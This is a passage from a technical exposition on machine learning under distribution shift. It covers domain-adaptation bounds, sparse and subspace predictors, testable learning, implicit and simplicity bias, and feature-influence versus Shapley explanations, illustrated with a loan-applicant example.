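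The proof for a small d uses interleaved points. In the lender's case, suppose every applicant in the old records had an income that was an odd number of pounds and defaulted, while every new applicant's income is an even number. Any income cut-off divides the two populations in almost the same proportions, so d is tiny. The new applicants may all repay or all default. Covariate shift permits both, because no income occurs in both populations. The lender's data are the same in either case. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 1, so one of them is at least one half.

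A real lender would dismiss the first possibility, having no reason to think that applicants with odd and even incomes repay differently. But dismissing it amounts to assuming a small λ, because if applicants with even incomes all repay and those with odd incomes all default, no cut-off does well on both groups. The theorem shows that this assumption has to come from somewhere other than the data.

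In the proof for small λ, Q lies in a region of the input space where P has little probability. Some cut-off then has a low combined error whichever way that region is labelled, and again the learner cannot tell from the data which labelling is correct.

The same paper tests the popular remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble inputs from Q. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. The candidate predictors output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. ERM puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gives a risk of 0.1. Now let Q contain only inputs above 0.9. If their labels are still 1, ERM gets them all wrong and re-weighting gets them all right. If their labels have changed to 0, the reverse is true. The learner receives exactly the same data in both cases, and d and λ are similar.

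These are worst cases with disjoint populations, but learning can also require many examples under milder conditions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, make very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, and also assume that a small class contains a perfect predictor for Q. The total number of examples the learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. Most of those examples can be unlabelled examples from Q, which are usually much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

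### Predictors that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues look for a condition that holds even when P and Q share no inputs. They reason that a change in a feature does no harm if neither the learned predictor nor the true labelling function uses it. A predictor is *k-sparse* if its output depends on at most k of the n input features. Let Feat(h) be the set of features h depends on, and let V be the VC dimension of the class of functions allowed on any k features.

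Their theorem assumes that the true function f is k-sparse and belongs to the class. For some constant C, suppose the number of training examples is at least

C · (V + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse h in the class that fits all the training labels has an error of at most ε on P, and on every distribution Q that has the same joint distribution as P over the features in A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f). All other features may change in any way.

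The part about P is ordinary learning theory. The part about Q also uses the fact that whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. If these features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, h and f are equally likely to disagree under both. If the distributions match only approximately, the argument instead uses the weight ratio restricted to the features in A, and a lower ratio again requires more examples.

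Searching through many more features requires relatively few extra examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features. There are no more than about 8 million predictors that depend on at most two of 1,000 binary features. For these, the error-free bound from 1963 requires about 1,900 examples for an error of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With a million features, it requires about 3,300.

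The red-pixel puzzle shows why the condition must include Feat(h). In that puzzle, f(x) = x₁ and h(x) = x₁ XOR x₂, where x₂ is the colour of the pixel and is 0 throughout training. When x₂ is 1, h is always wrong, although the distribution of x₁, the only feature the true label depends on, has not changed. When k is 2, the theorem applies to h, but it guarantees a low error only where x₂ remains 0. The predictor that outputs x₁ has the same accuracy in training and keeps its guarantee however x₂ changes.

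Setting k to 1 would exclude the XOR predictor but would not help the lender, because the age predictor and the income predictor each depend on one feature. Suppose that repayment depends only on income. If training returns the income predictor, A contains only income, and the guarantee holds however the ages of applicants change. If training returns the age predictor, A contains both features, and the guarantee fails once young people with high incomes begin to apply. The two predictors have identical scores on every sample from P, so the lender cannot tell from accuracy which guarantee it has. It would need a separate measurement to find out which features the predictor uses. It would also need to know which features determine repayment, and the theorem does not identify them.

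The condition is sufficient but not necessary. OR also depends on both features, so the theorem does not cover it once the data include young people with high incomes, but it classifies them correctly.

Aaronson and colleagues qualify the support that their census experiment gives the theorem. As models grew beyond about 100 active columns, they began to use columns whose distributions differed more between California and Texas, and their accuracy on Texans fell. But the measurements compared one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions, and nobody knows which columns the true function depends on. Greater sparsity did not always improve accuracy either, since a model with only eight columns scored 81.7 per cent on Texans, five points below the best.

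When labels are noisy, no predictor may fit them all, and the guarantee becomes weaker. Let opt be the lowest risk on P among the k-sparse predictors in the class, and let f* be the one that achieves λ. With A now equal to Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f*), and a weight ratio of at least r on those features, the predictor with the lowest training error satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε

With opt = 0.05, λ = 0.12 and a perfect match (r = 1), the limit is 17 per cent plus ε. If r falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 34 per cent plus ε. The limit no longer includes the discrepancy term, but it still depends on λ.

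### From features to subspaces

The number of features a rule uses depends on how the data is described. If the lender recorded the suitably scaled sum and difference of age and income instead of age and income themselves, a rule that had used only income would use both columns. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in a similar way.

Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to predictors of the form g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows. They call such a predictor a *subspace junta*, and it depends on x only through k weighted sums of the features. A is now the subspace spanned by the rows of W for both the learned predictor and the true function. P and Q must match after projection onto A but may differ arbitrarily in directions perpendicular to it. For example, if the true rule and the learned rule both use only the sum of coded age and coded income, then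 coded age minus coded income can change freely between P and Q. If the true rule uses income alone and the learned rule uses the sum, the two directions span the whole plane, so P and Q must match on everything.

This independence from the choice of description can require a sample size that grows in proportion to the number of features instead of its logarithm, because even with k = 1 the class can include all linear rules through the origin, whose VC dimension is n. A finite bound also requires restrictions on g. If g alternates between 0 and 1 on successive unit intervals, the class of all g(w·x) with w of length 1 has infinite VC dimension, even though g is fixed. Aaronson and colleagues prove a finite bound when g combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, which covers classifiers built from networks with piecewise polynomial units. They do not provide an algorithm for finding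 the relevant subspace.

### Learners that may decline

All of these results require someone to assume something about Q that may be false. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, replace part of the assumption with a test. Their learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and either returns a predictor or rejects. In the simplest version, one function in the class labels both populations correctly, and the learner must satisfy two conditions:

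- *Soundness*: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its predictor has an error of at most ε on Q.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

A learner could satisfy soundness alone by rejecting every time. Completeness prevents this, but it requires nothing of the learner when Q differs from P, so a rejection does not show that the predictor would have done badly.

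One method uses the *disagreement region*, the set of inputs on which the rules compatible with the training data give different answers. For example, with two features, a rule might divide the plane by a straight line through the origin. If the training data determine the line's angle to within one degree either way, the region consists of two opposite wedges of two degrees each. These contain 4/360, or about 1.1 per cent, of inputs spread evenly in all directions. The learner counts the inputs from Q that fall in the wedges and rejects if there are too many.

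The lender in the age-and-income example could use the same count. The four tied predictors disagree only about older people with low incomes and young people with high incomes. If 25 per cent of new applicants are in one of these groups, the lender knows before any of them has repaid or defaulted that the old records do not determine what to predict for them.

For lines that need not pass through the origin, or their equivalents in d dimensions, the region can be too hard to determine. If a rule gives nearly every training input the same label, the data contain little information about where its boundary lies, and Klivans and colleagues show that the disagreement method may then need a number of examples exponential in d. In that case their algorithm compares the *moments* of P and Q, which are averages of products of the features. If the moments agree closely, the rule must give nearly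 all inputs from Q the same label too, so the learner can predict that label for every input.

A more general method also uses moments. The learner rejects if any moment up to some degree differs too much between P and Q, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training labels. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same under P and Q when the moments agree. Klivans and colleagues use the method for decision trees and intersections of linear rules, among other classes.

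The efficient algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and they cover much simpler classes than modern neural networks. For some classes, testing is also far harder than learning. At a fixed accuracy, known algorithms learn convex sets from Gaussian data in time that grows roughly as 2^√d, but any learner that meets both conditions needs time exponential in d.

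The test uses no labels from Q, so it cannot detect a change in how inputs are labelled. When no function in the class fits both populations perfectly, the error after acceptance can be as high as a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid the dependence on λ.

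## How training chooses among predictors that fit equally well

When several predictors fit the lender's old records equally well, most training programs still return one of them. Which one they return depends on details that have nothing to do with the applicants. Some of these details are explicit, such as a penalty on large weights. Others come from the search itself, and researchers call their effect *implicit bias*.

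Least squares with two identical features is the simplest example. Let x₁ and x₂ always have the same value x in P, and let the label also be x. A linear predictor outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which on P is (w₁ + w₂)x, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. If the loss L is half the mean squared error, the slopes are

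∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂w₂ = (w₁ + w₂ − 1) · E[x²]

The slopes are equal, so each step adds the same amount to both weights and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. From (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (1/2, 1/2). From (1, −1), it ends at (3/2, −1/2). The two predictors agree on every input P produces, but when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first outputs 1/2 and the second −1/2. Training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can therefore return different predictors.

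In general, gradient descent here ends at the point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 closest to where it started. Starting from zero therefore gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, as if the loss included a very small penalty on that sum.

The units of the features also affect which predictor gradient descent reaches, even though the predictions on P stay the same. Suppose we change the first feature's units so that its values double. A perfect fit now requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the slope for w₁ is twice the slope for w₂. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at (2/5, 1/5), so the first feature supplies 2 × 2/5 = 4/5 of the output, compared with 1/2 before. If its values were instead multiplied by ten, it would supply 100/101.

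The update rule also affects which predictor training chooses. A method that uses only the sign of each slope and moves both weights by equal amounts would end at (1/3, 1/3) on the doubled scale. The first feature's share would be 2/3 instead of 4/5.

### Margins and skewed data

Classifiers are often trained to minimise the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·h(x))), where the label y is 1 or −1 and h(x) is the predictor's score. Once a linear predictor classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights reduces the loss further, so the weights keep growing while their direction settles. Examples near the decision boundary contribute most of the remaining loss, so further steps mainly move the boundary away from them. Under some conditions, the direction converges to that of the *maximum-margin* predictor, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

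Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, ask why such a procedure would use a spurious feature when the true one is sufficient. One of their examples is a classifier for cows and camels. Shape always identifies the animal, but most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Shape is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, background is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and their weights are w_S and w_B. The maximum-margin predictor has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Cows on grass require w_S + w_B ≥ 1, and cows on sand require w_S − w_B ≥ 1. The solution is w_S = 1 and w_B = 0, so the background has no influence even if 99 per cent of cows stand on grass.

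Real photographs vary in difficulty, which changes the weights. Suppose the many cows on grass include a hard case with a shape value of 1, while the few cows on sand all have a value of 3, and the camels mirror the cows. The second condition becomes 3w_S − w_B ≥ 1, and the smallest weights are now w_S = w_B = 1/2. Shape alone would still classify every training example correctly, with a margin of 1, but adding the background increases the margin to about 1.41. A cow on sand with a shape value of 1 would then score 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which is on the decision boundary.

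Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a *geometric skew*. They found it in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In both, the weights needed to separate a training set grow with its size, perhaps because a larger set contains more rare, hard cases. The minority group therefore needs smaller weights than the whole set. Let r be the size of the weight vector needed to separate the minority group, divided by the size needed for the whole set, using only the true features. For a background coded as ±1, their theorem shows that w_B lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, w_B is at least 0.8, and reversing the background lowers a score of 1 to −0.6 or less, so the example is misclassified. If r is 0.9, w_B is at most about 0.11.

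The second cause, *statistical skew*, arises because training stops after a finite time. Return to the version without hard cases, and let p be the share of animals on their usual background. The first steps of gradient descent increase w_S in proportion to 1 and w_B in proportion to 2p − 1, so the background gains weight at once. For the exponential loss, exp(−y·h(x)), and infinitely small steps starting from zero, the weights at time t are given by

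w_S + w_B = ln(1 + 2pt),  w_S − w_B = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

As t grows, w_B rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.1 for p = 0.9, and does not fall back. The background loses influence only because w_S keeps growing, in proportion to ln t. The ratio w_B/w_S is about 10 per cent at t = 100,000 and reaches 5 per cent only at about t = 5.8 billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same slow rate for a wider class of tasks, with a factor that increases with p.

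This remaining weight causes no errors while the background keeps its training strength, because w_S always exceeds w_B. If w_B is 10 per cent of w_S, a misleading background would need more than ten times its training strength to reverse a prediction.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the majority examples in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Repeating examples doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the repeated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. On these easy tasks, linear predictors don't rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect that harder tasks and deep networks can fail for other reasons too.

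### Simple features and textures

In the cow example, shape is as easy to use as background. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies features that differ in difficulty. It defines a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone.

In their best-known experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class combined a zero with a car, and the other combined a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, then randomised one half of the picture at a time so that it no longer matched the label. Randomising the photographs did not change any network's accuracy, while randomising the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The networks ignored the photographs even though they were learnable, since one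 of the networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

Shah and colleagues also tested artificial data in which the features did not predict equally well. A simple feature could predict at most 95 per cent of labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. Small networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on test data, even after a search over four training settings. Their training accuracy was at least 98 per cent, so they had apparently fitted individually most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong, which left little training error for the complex features to remove.

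Later work has supported the finding in similar settings. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used semi-artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the digit-and-photograph test with another network, which again relied on the digits. The paper also suggests that "lazy" training, in which the network keeps its random initial features, might reduce the bias.

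Evidence from natural photographs is harder to interpret. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across an image. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used software to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard CNN.

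The same architecture chose the shape 81 per cent of the time after training on photographs whose textures had been replaced with the styles of random paintings. This suggests that the architecture does not force a preference for texture, though the original photographs allow one. A network that could see only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so local detail is enough for much of the task.

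*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the interpretation. The artificial images had the misleading texture in the background as well as on the object, which gave texture an advantage. Burgert and colleagues instead reduced one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed the texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy, but the filter left roughly half of the measured texture in place, so this result does not show how well the network would do with no texture. When they cut images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, the network kept only 28 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for people and 62 per cent for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe.

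*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the 2018 images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet label, not just those on the short list, they identified the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers does not show how rarely a network recognises either. The change after training on painted images is still good evidence that data affect the choice of feature, but the 22.1 per cent is poor evidence of how much an ordinary network depends on texture in ordinary photographs.

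### The optimiser and the volume of weight space

One explanation of why networks end up with simple predictors is that gradient descent steers towards them. Another is that simple predictors occupy most of the weight space that fits the data, so almost any search that finds a fit will return a simple one.

In the example with two identical features, the explanations lead to the same result. Suppose we draw both weights independently from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs with w₁ + w₂ = 1. Among those pairs, the difference w₁ − w₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Gradient descent from weights drawn the same way also ends on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and it leaves w₁ − w₂ unchanged, so the final difference has the same distribution.

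A predictor's share of the fitting weights can also differ from the probability that training returns it. In the lender's linear classifier, age is coded as ±1 and income as ±2. The weight vectors that fit the old records cover 180 degrees of directions. About 127 degrees of these give the income predictor and 53 the age predictor, so a random choice among fitting weights returns the income predictor about 70 per cent of the time. Gradient descent on the logistic loss only adds multiples of (1, 2) to the starting weights, and with enough training it returns the income predictor from every start.

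Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a Bayesian version of the volume argument. Let u be a solution, ℓ(u) its average loss on n examples, and Z the total posterior weight, before normalisation, of a small region around u. For large n,

−ln Z ≈ n·ℓ(u) + λ(u)·ln n

The *local learning coefficient*, λ(u), is lower for simpler solutions, which have broader regions of low loss around them. If two solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the region around the simpler one grow as n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference in λ. With a difference of 2, ten times as many examples make the odds 100 times as high.

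This is consistent with the earlier result that data from P leave the odds between two equivalent predictors unchanged, because each region also contains predictors that fit slightly less well. More data rule these out, and do so faster around the solution with the higher λ.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that most of this theory concerns Bayesian inference, and that the weights gradient descent finds are not necessarily the most probable ones. Shah and colleagues found the same bias with several optimisers, activation functions and forms of regularisation, as we would expect if volume caused it, but all the optimisers they tested use gradients. In the repetition experiment, the copied examples did not change which weights classify every example correctly, so the volume of those weights cannot explain the difference. The optimiser clearly matters in linear classification, but it is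 uncertain how much it adds to the effect of volume in large networks, because neither experiment compared gradient descent with random sampling from the same weight space.

### Architecture, encoding and data diversity

Changing the architecture can change which predictor training selects, even when the set of available predictors stays the same. In the earlier example of two identical features, with the first on the doubled scale, we can replace each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ, as in a simple two-layer network. The network can still represent every linear predictor, but the gradient for each factor is now proportional to the other factor, so a weight grows faster as it gets larger. If all four factors start at 0.01, gradient descent with small steps ends with the first feature supplying 99.3 per cent of the output, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary weights.

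Aguilar and colleagues compared architectures on predicting the orbital periods of planets outside the solar system from each planet's distance to its star and the star's mass. They trained on planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars and tested on planets further out. With logarithms as inputs, linear regression had an error of 4.2 per cent in the training range and a neural network had 4.4 per cent. On the planets further out, the error was 3.8 per cent for linear regression and 60.9 per cent for the network. Kepler's third law makes the relation between the logarithms linear, and only linear regression extends that relation beyond the training range.

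In another task, the position encoding mattered more than the architecture. The label depended only on an item's position in a repeating cycle. Aguilar and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and S4D. With position encoded as the sine and cosine of the correct cycle, all three had an average error of at most 0.2 per cent beyond the training positions. With the standard sinusoidal encoding, which uses a fixed set of other periods, the error was 98 to 99 per cent, about as bad as guessing. Both encodings gave almost no error within the training range. Other encodings had adjustable periods and could have represented the correct cycle, but training did not reliably find it.

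The encoding of the input can change a model's behaviour even after training. TabPFN is a pretrained model that predicts from a table of examples without further training. On the sine function, its error outside the range of those examples was 226 per cent with x as input and 0.1 per cent with sin x and cos x.

A partly correct encoding may be worse than none. On a task with four interacting periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave the correct encoding to only some of them, and the error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60. With no special encoding it was 0.35.

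Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data. Their networks saw an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and then had to complete a new sequence in the same pattern. The intended method is to compare the example's third item with its first two. In some training sets, half the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, so a network could infer the pattern from the identity of the third item alone.

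All the networks were close to perfect on new data from their own training distribution. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that items seen only as A now appeared as B. When every item had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 items failed this test, but those with larger vocabularies passed. Results were similar for transformers and for a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention mechanism.

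Li and Webb also looked for an internal representation of the pattern. They altered the network's activity at the third item and counted how often its answer changed to the one the other pattern required. This happened 5 per cent of the time with 100 items and two patterns, and 95 per cent of the time with ten patterns. Networks with small vocabularies and two patterns also developed the representation if training continued long after they had become accurate.

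They conclude that data diversity matters more than architecture for this mechanism. That conclusion covers small networks on controlled tasks, and these networks reproduced only part of the mechanism found in large language models. The planet data show that architecture can be decisive, so which matters more probably depends on the task.

### Diffusion models outside the supervised region

In the examples so far, behaviour off the training distribution matters only if unusual inputs arrive. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, encounter such inputs every time they run. During training, a network learns to remove noise added to training images. If it matched its training target everywhere, it would only reproduce those images.

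*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why this does not happen. At most noise levels, nearly all noisy training inputs lie in thin shells around the training images. When the model generates an image, its path leaves these shells after a few steps. Larger networks matched the target more closely inside the shells and less closely outside them.

Song and colleagues tested whether this freedom matters by training the network to match the same target over a wider region. They still computed the target from a small set of images, but they made the training inputs by adding noise to a much larger set. The network began to reproduce images from the small set, which showed that its ability to generate new images had depended on the region where training had not constrained its output.

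The noise gives every input some probability, so the training objective has a single best solution. But inputs outside the shells are too rare to affect training, so predictors that differ only there fit almost equally well. The network's output on those inputs depends partly on its architecture. At the same training loss, networks with more convolutional layers produced better images, although transformers reached a low loss with less computation.

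### When the simplest predictor is the intended one

A preference for simplicity helps when the intended predictor is the simpler one for the network being trained, as we would expect in the red-pixel puzzle. In the digit-and-photograph pictures, it favours the shortcut, because telling a zero from a one takes a simpler function than telling a car from a truck.

In Li and Webb's experiment, small vocabularies led to the shortcut and large ones to the intended method. Both methods are perfect on the training distribution when every item has a fixed role. But the shortcut requires the network to store a role for each item, so it becomes more complicated as the vocabulary grows, while the intended method, which compares items, does not. This difference probably explains why vocabulary size mattered, and it suggests that diverse data can help even if it includes no example on which the two methods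 disagree.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious features in natural data tend to be simple, which would make the bias generally harmful off the training distribution. In their example, a classifier for swans and bears could use colour and be right about almost everything except polar bears. But the experiments do not show how often this happens in practice, because they use features that the researchers chose to be simple. The cow example also shows that a network can learn to use a spurious feature that is no simpler than the true one and predicts the label less well.

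If the training data include some polar bears, the Bayesian approximation indicates how many examples may be needed before the shape rule becomes more probable than the colour rule. Suppose the colour rule's average loss is 0.001 higher than the shape rule's, and its λ is 5 lower. The colour rule remains more probable until 0.001n exceeds 5 ln n, at about 55,000 examples. If the data contain no polar bears and the two rules have equal loss, more examples only increase the odds in favour of the colour rule.

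## Why accuracy does not determine which features a predictor uses

After training, the lender may need to know whether the predictor uses age. Sen and colleagues point out that American law may allow a lender to base decisions on income, even if this means refusing more young people, but may not allow it to base them directly on age. The lender cannot tell from accuracy whether the predictor uses age, because the income and age predictors are equally accurate on P.

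### Redrawing one feature

Sen and colleagues measure the use of a feature by changing it and leaving the others alone. Take an applicant X from P and give feature j a new value, drawn from the usual distribution of that feature but independently of everything else about the applicant. For income, this amounts to giving the applicant the income of somebody else picked at random. Call the altered applicant X′. The *influence* of feature j on a predictor h is the probability that the output changes:

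ι_j(h) = Pr(h(X) ≠ h(X′))

Suppose again that half the applicants are young with low incomes and half are older with high incomes. A redrawn income is the same as the old one half of the time. The other half of the time, X′ is equally likely to be a young person with a high income or an older person with a low income, and neither combination has any probability under P. So half of the queries concern off-distribution inputs, the only inputs on which the four zero-risk predictors differ.

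AND predicts default for every young applicant, whatever their income. The output changes only if the applicant is older and the new income is low. This happens in a quarter of all cases, so income has an influence of 1/4. The same reasoning gives the other values.

| Predictor | Influence of income | Influence of age |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/2 | 0 |
| Age | 0 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | 1/4 | 1/4 |

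The two influences add up to 1/2 in every row. Each missing combination is one change away from a young applicant who defaults and one change away from an older applicant who repays. Whatever a predictor outputs for that combination, exactly one of the two changes alters the output. In this example, zero risk fixes the total influence, but its division between income and age depends on the outputs for the missing combinations, which cannot be tested with data from P.

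Influence does not identify the predictor either. AND and OR have the same influences, yet they give opposite answers on both missing combinations.

### How far influence can vary

Let φ be a region of inputs with probability at most ε under P, and let γ be the probability that X lies outside φ and X′ lies inside it. Sen and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any predictor h, there are two predictors that each differ from h with probability at most ε under P. Feature j has an influence of at least γ/2 on one of them and at most 1 − γ/2 on the other.

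In the proof, the new predictor's output at each input in φ is the result of a fair coin toss, and its output everywhere else is the same as h's. With probability γ, X lies outside φ and X′ lies inside it. The outputs at X and X′ then differ for half of the possible tosses, so these cases contribute γ/2 to the average influence. The remaining cases have probability 1 − γ, so they contribute between 0 and 1 − γ. The average influence therefore lies between γ/2 and 1 − γ/2. At least one set of tosses gives an influence no lower than this average, and at least one gives an influence no higher than it.

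In the lender's case, φ consists of the two missing combinations, so ε = 0 and γ = 1/2. The theorem guarantees one predictor on which income has an influence of at least 1/4, and one on which it has an influence of at most 3/4. AND alone satisfies both bounds. The theorem therefore does not show that income's influence differs between tied predictors, even though Sen and colleagues call an influence "unconstrained" when the theorem's conditions hold. The list of four predictors shows that income's influence does differ, ranging from 0 to 1/2.

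A more direct construction gives this range without a list. Suppose φ has probability zero under P, and the other features determine the output of h on everything P produces, as age does here. One predictor equivalent to h on P uses only the other features everywhere, so feature j has no influence on it. A second equivalent predictor gives the opposite output to the first inside φ and the same output elsewhere. Its output changes exactly when X′ falls in φ, so feature j has an influence of γ.

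The size of γ depends on how closely the features are related. If they are independent, X′ has the same distribution as X, so γ cannot exceed ε and the theorem guarantees very little. But influence can vary widely even when the relation is imperfect. If each missing combination makes up 0.1 per cent of applicants, the income and age predictors give different outputs for only 0.2 per cent of them, yet income has an influence of 1/2 on the income predictor and 0 on the age predictor.

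Two predictors must have similar influences if they also agree on the redrawn inputs. Suppose g and h differ at X with probability at most ε₁, and at X′ with probability at most ε₂. Theorem 2 then gives

|ι_j(g) − ι_j(h)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

If g and h agree at both X and X′, either both outputs change or neither does. The influences can therefore differ only because of cases where g and h disagree at X or at X′, which have total probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

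For the income and age predictors, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 1/2, and their income influences do differ by 1/2. AND and OR also disagree on half of the redrawn inputs but have equal influences, so the converse of the theorem is false. One remedy suggested by the theorem, which Sen and colleagues pursue, is to label some redrawn inputs and add them to the training data.

### The case for realistic inputs

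One might object that a predictor's answers about kinds of applicants that never appear are irrelevant. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to a family of explanation methods that combine feature values from different examples. Combining the pixels of several handwritten digits, for instance, produces images that don't look like any digit. A neural network has not been trained on such inputs and may behave unpredictably on them, so Frye and colleagues see little reason to base an explanation on its outputs there.

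They work with *Shapley values*, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the earnings rise when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. To explain a prediction, the features become the members and the predictor's output becomes the earnings. With two features there are two orders, so

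credit(income) = ½[v(income) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(age)]

Here v is the output the predictor gives, on average, when only the named features are known.

A predictor needs a value for every feature, so unknown values have to be filled in. The standard method draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known features. Frye and colleagues call this *off-manifold* because the resulting inputs can lie far from the region, or manifold, that the data occupy. Their *on-manifold* alternative draws the unknown values only from people who share the known ones.

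Take an older applicant with a high income, and let the income predictor output 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

| Features known | Off-manifold value | On-manifold value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. If we know only that the applicant is older, the off-manifold method gives them a random income, which is high half the time. The on-manifold method gives them the income of another older person, which is always high.

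The off-manifold values give income a credit of 1/2 and age a credit of 0. For all four predictors, the off-manifold credits for this applicant equal the influences in the earlier table. The on-manifold values give income and age 1/4 each, so age receives half the credit even though this predictor does not use age.

On-manifold credit is the same for all four predictors because the calculation uses their outputs only on inputs that P produces. Any two predictors that are equivalent on P therefore get the same credits. This removes the ambiguity, but nobody can then use these credits to tell the income predictor from the age predictor.

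Frye and colleagues have good evidence that off-manifold credit can mislead. They built artificial datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation of why such a point is an outlier must give those five the most credit. A detector identified every outlier, but about a quarter of the off-manifold explanations were wrong even with very little noise, and about two thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often. The off-manifold method failed because it combines features from different points, which itself creates outliers.

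In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features such as their use of other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its on-manifold credit in the original forest. They also show that for a predictor that outputs the true probability of each label, on-manifold credit depends only on how well the features predict the label. On-manifold credit therefore describes the information in the data, and it may reveal little about how an accurate predictor arrives at its outputs.

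For the income predictor, age's on-manifold credit comes from its correlation with income. If age and income became independent and the predictor stayed the same, that credit would fall from 1/4 to zero.

On-manifold credit is best understood as measuring what a feature reveals about the decisions that applicants from P receive, and influence as measuring whether changing that feature alone would change the decision. Under the income predictor, someone who knows an applicant's age can work out the decision, so credit for age is reasonable. But age has no influence, because the decision would be the same if the applicant had a different age and the same income. On-manifold credit is relevant to a regulator checking whether young people get fewer loans, while influence is relevant to a young person with a high income who wants to know whether age alone could lead to a refusal.

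The objection to unrealistic inputs is strongest when the inputs could never occur, as with the jumbled digits. It is weaker for the lender, because young people with high incomes do exist, even though the records contain none. But influence gives both missing combinations equal weight, and later applicants may include only one of them. If young people with high incomes begin to apply and the other missing group does not, AND refuses all of these new applicants and OR accepts them all, even though the two predictors have equal influences.

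### Reliance across all accurate predictors

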